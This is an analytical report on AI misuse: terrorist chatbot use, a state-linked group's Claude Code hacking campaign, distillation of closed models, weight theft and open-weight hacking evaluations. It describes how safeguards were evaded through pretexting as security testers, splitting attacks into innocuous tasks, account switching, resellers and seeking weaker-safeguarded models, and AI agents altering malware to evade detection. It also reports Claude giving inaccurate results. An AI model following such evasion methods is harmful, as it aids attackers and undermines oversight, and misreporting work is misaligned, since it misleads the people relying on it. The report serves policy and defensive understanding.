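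*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a good case for scepticism. It argues that terrorist groups are usually cautious about new methods, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose the organisation. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and they work well enough. AI may make planning more efficient, but it cannot supply trust, money, discipline or combat experience. CSIS therefore expects AI to lower barriers and produce small, cumulative changes, and thinks it unlikely to transform terrorism suddenly.

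Juelich presents the findings as a challenge to the view that jihadists are slow to adopt AI. That challenge seems right about speed, but the study and the sceptics differ little on the size of the effect. Better maintenance, smaller raiding parties and reviews after an attack are the sort of cumulative changes that CSIS has in mind. The main obstacle to AI-assisted terrorism that CSIS identifies, the lack of an organisation, applies least to Boko Haram, which already has commanders, weapons and territory. CSIS also notes that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

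Chatbots also fit armed groups' known preference for cheap and simple tools. Broekaret and Clarke, who examined the Islamic State's record of innovation, cite a theory that violent extremists also favour tools that are easy to conceal and available off the shelf. A chatbot subscription is both. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would suit terrorists even better, because no company can monitor its use or withdraw it.

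Investigators often have better evidence about lone attackers and small cells. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (ICCT, 2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which attackers had used chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a wider count of more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. CSIS reports that investigators in India allege the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a device.

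In such cases, police can seize a phone and read the conversation, so the use of AI is much easier to establish than in Nigeria, but its effect is not. The Delhi suspect allegedly also used YouTube, which might have been enough on its own. Some or all of the 70 deaths linked to AI might have happened without it. The counts also leave out attackers who used a chatbot and were never caught, and would-be attackers who were discouraged when a chatbot refused to help.

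None of these cases is yet a major cyber, biological or chemical attack of the kind the Belfer Center's pre-mortem considers. Boko Haram's reported gains from chatbots are more ordinary, but they could affect many more attacks.

### What the companies can do about it

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of security and had improved their safeguards since the spring. Big technology companies responded similarly to Juelich's study. They may be right that their safeguards have improved, as GAO's results are from April and Juelich did not test the latest safeguards. But the models have also become more capable since then, so any harmful answer they still give may be more useful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current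 state.

Hosting a model does give a company powers that Meta did not have over ChatBIT. The clearest example of these powers in practice is a weapons case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, and was also working on longer-range missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, partly because the cell disguised what it was doing.

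The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and passed on what it knew. The cell lost its programming help, and investigators got an unusually early view of a weapons programme, which they would normally have to piece together from recovered hardware. But the ban came after the test, and by then the cell had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, which Anthropic could not take back.

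Boko Haram's chatbot use would be harder to spot because many of its units' questions were ordinary. A question about a motorcycle's suspension looks the same whether it comes from a fighter or a mechanic. A VPN hides the user's location, and helpers abroad can open the accounts. The group is more vulnerable in how it organised its access. A few accounts served many fighters, so a single ban could temporarily cut off a whole chain of command from the chatbot. Each subscription also requires a payment that investigators might trace.

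The group could switch to another provider if one company banned it. The six chatbots in Juelich's study belong to six companies, five American and one Chinese, and each company can ban only its own users. If each had an 80% chance of catching the group in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that all six would catch it would be about 26% (0.8⁶). In most months, the group would therefore keep access to at least one chatbot. A banned user can also return under another name.

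Company rules are reasonably strong on the content test, because they forbid help with attacks, but weak on the participation test, because no rule requires all six companies to act together. Sharing information would help, and Anthropic says it did this in its weapons cases so that other companies could act against the same people. Extending the practice to DeepSeek would require American and Chinese companies to cooperate, and Chow reports calls for the two governments to act on terrorist misuse of chatbots. Juelich also wants companies to test their safeguards against groups that share methods, receive coaching, switch accounts and keep coming back. GAO's testers worked on one platform at a time, so even their tests may have been easier for the companies to withstand than Boko Haram's attempts would be.

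If hosted chatbots became much harder to misuse, some groups would probably move to models without safeguards. House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes an April briefing by a federally backed research centre, which found that extremists were already turning to such models increasingly often. Boko Haram would have to run a small model on a laptop or find somebody abroad to run a larger one. It would probably get somewhat worse answers, but the companies that now host its chatbots would not see its questions.

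## State-backed hacking with Claude, and the copying of closed models

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a hacking group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, spent ten days tracing and banning its accounts, and announced in November that the Chinese state was behind it.

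Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so a hostile state that wants Claude's abilities has to use the model covertly, train another model on its answers, or steal the weights.

### People and model in GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the campaign. The hackers chose the targets and wrote a program that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. A person then had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take.

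In one example from the report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, which involved copying a database, Claude took 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. At its busiest, the group's system sent Claude several requests a second, far faster than anyone could type.

Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it is rough, and it leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the program was the hardest part and that people did it. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. Team size is a more useful measure of uplift, but nobody can say how much labour AI saved without knowing how many people GTG-1002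 had.

The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each small job looked legitimate by itself. Claude was also an unreliable colleague: it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. (CyberScoop's article says that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is roughly the number it targeted.)

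### Who did it, and what was new

According to Klein, GTG-1002 shared infrastructure and habits with earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours are weak evidence because many people work them and a careful impostor could copy them. The shared infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or whom they had targeted.

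Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unfamiliar with the details, called Anthropic's accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He addressed none of Anthropic's points, though Anthropic had published few that could be answered.

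Security experts disagreed about the report. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done equally well.

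These criticisms of the evidence are fair, but they don't overturn the main finding. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated, and thought the new elements were how the group coordinated them and the volume of work. Anthropic largely agrees, and its own report found that the group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available software.

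Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them. She suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than anything they could run privately. They also lost little by being caught, beyond some accounts and the time to set up new ones.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until the products no longer detected it. Most of this evidence again comes from Anthropic, although Microsoft had described one of the group's methods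 two months earlier.

### How answers become training data

A company that wants to copy a hosted model can usually work only from the model's answers. The company sends this "teacher" model a very large number of questions and discards the poor replies. It then fine-tunes its own "student" model on the rest, much as the ChatBIT team fine-tuned Llama on military dialogues.

The text of an answer contains much less information than the teacher's weights. Suppose at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "bridge" a 70% chance of coming next, "crossing" 25% and all other words 5%. Someone with the weights could train the student to match all these probabilities by reducing −Σ *q* log *p*, where *q* is the teacher's probability for each word and *p* is the student's. A customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, say "bridge". The error is then just −log *p* for "bridge", and the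 student needs many similar examples to learn that "crossing" was also acceptable. This is one reason copying a model through its answers requires so many answers.

Companies particularly want the reasoning that a teacher model writes out before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With this method, the student learns from the teacher's scores and does not have to imitate its text.

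Distillation has limits. The student model must already be fairly capable, and it learns little about subjects the teacher model wasn't asked about.

Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. That is plausible, because exchanges about programming contain few refusals for the model to imitate, and account monitoring stays with the provider. The distilled model's developer can add its own safeguards, though. Anthropic also says its experiments found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges barely touched on those subjects. A general improvement in reasoning would explain this, but Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect.

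### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and its reply. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for about 29 million more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Its September report extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies and gave much larger totals:

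| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
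| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

The June figure for Alibaba partly covers the same weeks as the September one, so the two should not be added together. The totals also mix different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

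A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person, including video from cameras outside military sites in Chengdu. The request was forwarded to Claude, so the user unknowingly received help from a closed American model, and Anthropic learned what the user was doing.

The US government supported the accusations in September with NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had copied versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. They described distillation as the core of the companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

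The agencies did not say that Beijing had ordered the copying, which would be a much stronger claim than saying it was aware. The Chinese state can still benefit. All four model families that the PLA wanted for an internal network in May 2026 come from companies that Anthropic and the agencies accuse of copying.

Some details in the agencies' warning are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The list of models that Moonshot copied includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download for free. These slips are a good reason to want the underlying evidence, though they do not refute the general accusation.

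### The replies, and the trouble with counting

AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Commerce Ministry had denied two months earlier that Chinese companies distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

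The ministry is right that the technique is common. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. It objects to copying somebody else's model without permission and through false accounts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, calling the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

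Independent researchers also doubted American officials' allegation that Moonshot had copied US models to build Kimi K3. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some emphasised the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Outsiders find the claims hard to check, partly because a single exchange used to copy a model can look like ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might also write.

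The number of requests from one account may not reveal much either. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news story, says the campaign described in the June letter ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Its 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 each. No person would type that many, but a business running automated software on Claude might well send them.

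Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and the same narrow subjects. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours, which would be unlikely among unconnected customers.

The counts could still be too high or too low. Distillers often reach Claude through resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", which run thousands of accounts and mix the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The totals may include some of these customers. On the other hand, SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved from other people's use of Claude. Those people were using Claude normally, so Anthropic had no suspicious pattern to find.

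The evidence that Chinese companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale is fairly strong, even though the accuser holds most of it. How much the answers improved their models is far less certain. The US agencies infer that distillation was essential from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That scale and sophistication show that the companies thought distillation worth the trouble, but not how good their models would have been without it. Finding that out would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do.

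### Stealing secrets and weights

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was modest. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The documents described the chips and software used in the data centres where Google trains large models. They were trade secrets, and the charges did not include theft of model weights.

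In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. That August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

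Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received one day less than a year. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026), and is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

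Prosecutors in this case had a named defendant, the stolen files and an 11-day trial, and still could not prove a link to the Chinese state to the standard of a criminal court. Anthropic's "high confidence" attribution of GTG-1002 never had to meet that standard. Intelligence judgements seldom do, and it would be unreasonable to ignore them all for that reason, but they are a different kind of finding from a criminal verdict.

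There is little public evidence of how well AI laboratories could resist theft by a state, and most of it is indirect. Ding copied documents for nearly a year with no proven help from a government. State-backed hackers have also broken into other technology companies. GTG-1002 searched one company's databases for proprietary information, and the Russian group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. AI laboratories presumably guard their weights more carefully than most companies guard a database. But there is no well-documented public case of a state trying to steal a leading model's weights, so it is hard to tell whether their defences are good or just untested, and a successful theft might have gone unnoticed.

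Weights are easier to protect than documents in one respect, because the file is so large. A connection of ten gigabits per second could send a one-terabyte model out of a data centre in about 13 minutes. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives the laboratory far more time to notice. Ding's 2,000 pages would probably have taken minutes to send under the same limit.

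The limit would not stop an employee who can attach a portable drive. Laboratories also have to load the weights onto many machines to serve customers, sometimes in other companies' data centres, and each site is another place to defend.

Stolen weights would give a thief the whole model at once, without having to send it millions of questions. But they would soon be outdated, because better models come out every few months. Knowledge of how to build a training system, which is what Ding took, probably stays useful for longer.

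### What the provider can see and do

A provider can see the most when a state secretly uses its model. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's instructions, reconstruct its methods and warn the victims. It could also stop the work by closing the accounts, though it could not recover the data the group had already taken. For a state, the main drawback of renting a model from a rival country's company is that the company can see what the state is doing.

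With distillation, the provider sees the questions and answers but not the training that follows. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group and kept the answers it already had. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, to make future answers less useful for training.

The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. That might spoil a student model without alerting its developer. But distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use, so some honest customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

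Once somebody steals the weights, the provider is roughly in Meta's position after the release of Llama. The only good time to detect the theft is while it is happening.

### Whether this adds up to a standard

Each provider's terms of use are a private standard, like Meta's licence for Llama, but they are easier to enforce because the provider hosts the model. The terms differ between providers. Anthropic refuses to serve companies in China or their subsidiaries abroad. According to the Taiwanese story, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms it links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because US export rules did not cover Singapore in the same way as mainland China.

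A strict provider can push a customer towards a less strict one. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

Identity checks have a similar gap. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks should work well against throwaway accounts with false names, but they are less useful against stolen credentials, because the account's real owner is a genuine customer who would pass. MiniMax avoided the problem by setting up a shell company with no obvious connection to it and reselling access to American models.

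Sharing threat reports comes closest to a common practice among AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate on detecting distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. Anthropic has also begun to publish indicators of compromise for some cases, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint about GTG-1002. But a company that receives a warning does not have to ban anyone. Outsiders also cannot inspect the logs, so they must rely mainly on the account of the company that reports a breach, which is also the company harmed by it.

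The law adds little to the companies' own bans. Fortune (2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model" (an API lets other programs use a hosted model). The White House called unauthorised distillation "unacceptable" in an April memo, but export rules mostly covered chips and, after an order in June, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The US government could sanction the accused companies, as it did Ding's, but that would punish past copying without recovering the copied answers.

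Together, these measures form an informal standard among a few American companies. They do reasonably well on content and better than Meta's licence on detection, but poorly on participation, because neither the Chinese developers nor the resellers who supply them take part. Governments could require resellers to check their customers. But many resellers operate from China, so Beijing would have to enforce the rule there, and it denies that Chinese companies are copying American models.

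## Kimi K3 and the effect of withholding a model

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At first Moonshot offered it only through its own service. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, which lets other companies run K3 on their own machines.

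American developers were withholding the weights of models that were better at hacking. Withholding a model denies an enemy the capability only until someone else publishes a similar one, so the value of doing so depends on how long that takes and on who lacks access in the meantime.

### The joint assessment

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills before the weights were due out. Their results, published a week after the release, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

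ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, into working attacks. Models earn partial credit for earlier stages, such as making the faulty code crash. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, had scored 24%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

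In the last and most serious stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of about 20. All of K3's 32% score was therefore partial credit. A partial attack can save a skilled hacker some work but is of little use to a beginner.

The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

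Several caveats apply:

- The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who cannot get past safeguards, the practical gap between K3 and the closed models was probably smaller than the scores suggest.
- Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.
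- Ten attempts are very few. A model that really succeeds 30% of the time would manage no more than one success in ten about 15% of the time. The zero out of 41 is firmer: if K3 could exploit one such flaw in ten, it would have only about a 1% chance of failing on all of them.
- The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms. It also contained a deliberate route through, and the testers gave the model its first foothold.

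Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a few closed models could once break into a weakly defended network unaided, and that this is no longer true. Their conclusion is compatible with Shen's headline that K3 was well behind, because a model can lag far behind the best and still be capable of breaking into such a network.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the size of the lag

K3 was Moonshot's best model only until 23 October, when the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the new model's weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, when it practises tasks and training reinforces what works.

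Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model still scored nearly 48 points higher than K3. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone hindered by the cuts could download that model instead.

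AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, rated it level with Claude Mythos 5, a model from June to which Anthropic restricts access. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model finished the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

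That puts the open-weight lag in hacking at four to five months, counting from June to the publication of the weights. Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found in July that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months. That estimate is based on GLM-5.3, not a Kimi model.

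The gap is smaller across general abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for K3. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

These figures are rough. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Even two indexes from the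 same testing firm can give different results. K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka uses, but two points ahead on the one cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

### What it takes to run K3

Anybody can download K3's weights, but few people own a machine that can run them. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs such models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least eighteen accelerators.

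In practice the owner needs more accelerators, because the text the model is processing also takes up memory and servers usually hold eight accelerators each. A realistic installation would be three servers with 24 accelerators. If each accelerator costs $25,000, that comes to $600,000 before the servers, networking and electricity. Ten newer accelerators with 141 gigabytes each could just about hold the weights. Storing the parameters more precisely, at eight bits each, would fill 35 of the 80-gigabyte accelerators.

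Very large models usually use only a small part of their weights for each word. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next word may need a different part. A user could keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but makes the model very slow. That might do for a single question, but hacking requires the model to work through far more text. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for one run, and at ten tokens a second, even ten million take almost twelve days.

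Lone attackers and most armed groups cannot afford the hardware to run K3 themselves, but armies, intelligence services and successful ransomware gangs can. North Korea could pay for three servers out of its cryptocurrency thefts, though it would have to buy them through middlemen because of chip controls.

Renting the hardware is more affordable than buying it for almost everyone. At $3 an hour each, 24 accelerators cost about $1,700 a day, and a gang that needs them for a weekend does not have to buy any. The cloud company may ask for identification, but it normally does not see what the customer's model writes.

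Hardware is more of an obstacle to running K3 privately than to using it, because it is cheaper still to pay somebody who already runs the model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. AISI put the cost of each successful attack on its simulated networks at about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Moonshot can monitor and ban its customers, as Anthropic does, but now that the weights are public, a company with no interest in monitoring its customers can host the model too.

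Smaller models will eventually remove much of that obstacle. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI from a year or less earlier. If that is still true, and also applies to hacking, a hobbyist's computer could do in late 2027 what K3.1 Pro does now. A militia with one laptop has to wait longer than a state with a data centre, but perhaps not much more than a year longer.

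### Commey's model of who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. The paper turns this into a simple calculation. It treats the arrival of an adequate substitute as a random event that is equally likely at every moment. If substitutes arrive at a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and an actor's chance of having one by time *t* is

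1 − e^(−λ*t*).

Let *q* be the capability that the actor gains from the model. If the developer publishes it today, an actor who would have found a substitute by time *t* anyway is no better off at that point. Only the others are, so on average release adds

*q* · e^(−λ*t*).

Commey's baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state hacking groups, and 0.70 for defenders, because a hospital or a volunteer programmer cannot steal weights or buy access through a shell company. Neither rate was measured. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders have a substitute, so release adds 0.39*q* for adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, defenders lose more from withholding. With these rates, that is still true at one year as long as the model is at least 78% as useful to defenders as to adversaries.

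An actor's rate is the sum of the rates for each route, so guarding the weights achieves little when other routes are faster. Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.60 for foreign releases, 0.25 for distillation and 0.10 for theft. Perfect security against theft would lower it to 0.85, and their chance of a substitute within a year would fall only from 61% to 57%.

Opportunists, such as petty criminals and lone attackers, can't steal or distil a model, so their λ is close to zero, e^(−λ*t*) is close to one, and release gives them nearly all of *q*. The harm they do with it can easily outweigh the defenders' advantage over sophisticated adversaries, which is 0.11*q* in the baseline. If a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries, release becomes harmful on balance once opportunists do more than 11% as much damage with that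 unit as those adversaries do. This calculation leaves out both the disadvantage of being unable to recall the model and the everyday benefits of having it.

Lee and Barry's lag allows a rough check on the baseline. If 6.5 months, the middle of their range, is the average wait for a substitute, then λ is 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.85 per year. That is nearly twice the rate that Commey assumes even for sophisticated adversaries:

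| Time since the withheld model appeared | Defenders, λ = 0.70 | Sophisticated adversaries, λ = 0.95 | Average wait of 6.5 months, λ = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 21% | 37% |
| 6 months | 30% | 38% | 60% |
| 12 months | 50% | 61% | 84% |
| 24 months | 75% | 85% | 98% |

The percentages in the last column are rough. The formula treats a lag between two sets of test scores as an average waiting time, which it is not, and this lag comes from a single open-weight model. The formula also assumes that a substitute is as likely to appear in the first week as in the thirtieth, but training one takes months. AISI's measured lags all fell between four and ten months. If that pattern continues, 37% is too high for three months and 84% is too low for twelve.

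A model with scores similar to a withheld model's may not be an adequate substitute for it. In July, K3 was a reasonable substitute when the target was a neglected office network, but not when the attacker needed a finished attack on Chrome.

The argument about opportunists has a more basic problem. In Commey's model, each group finds its substitute independently, but an open-weight release reaches everybody on the same day. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, state hackers, hospitals and petty criminals could all download it. The opportunists' λ is then well above zero, at least for those who can pay for hosting. They still gain the most when a developer publishes a model that nothing else matches, but only because they get that capability some months earlier than they otherwise would. The defenders' disadvantage also shrinks, because they no longer need to steal or distil a model to get a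 substitute.

The full version of Commey's model compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, and Commey does not claim to settle the matter. Commey's model is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about than for deciding whether Moonshot should have published K3.

### Giving defenders a head start

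One of Commey's four policies is a compromise in which the developer gives the model to selected defenders first and publishes it later. The head start works only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute or the developer publishes the model.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a similarly capable open-weight model was available.

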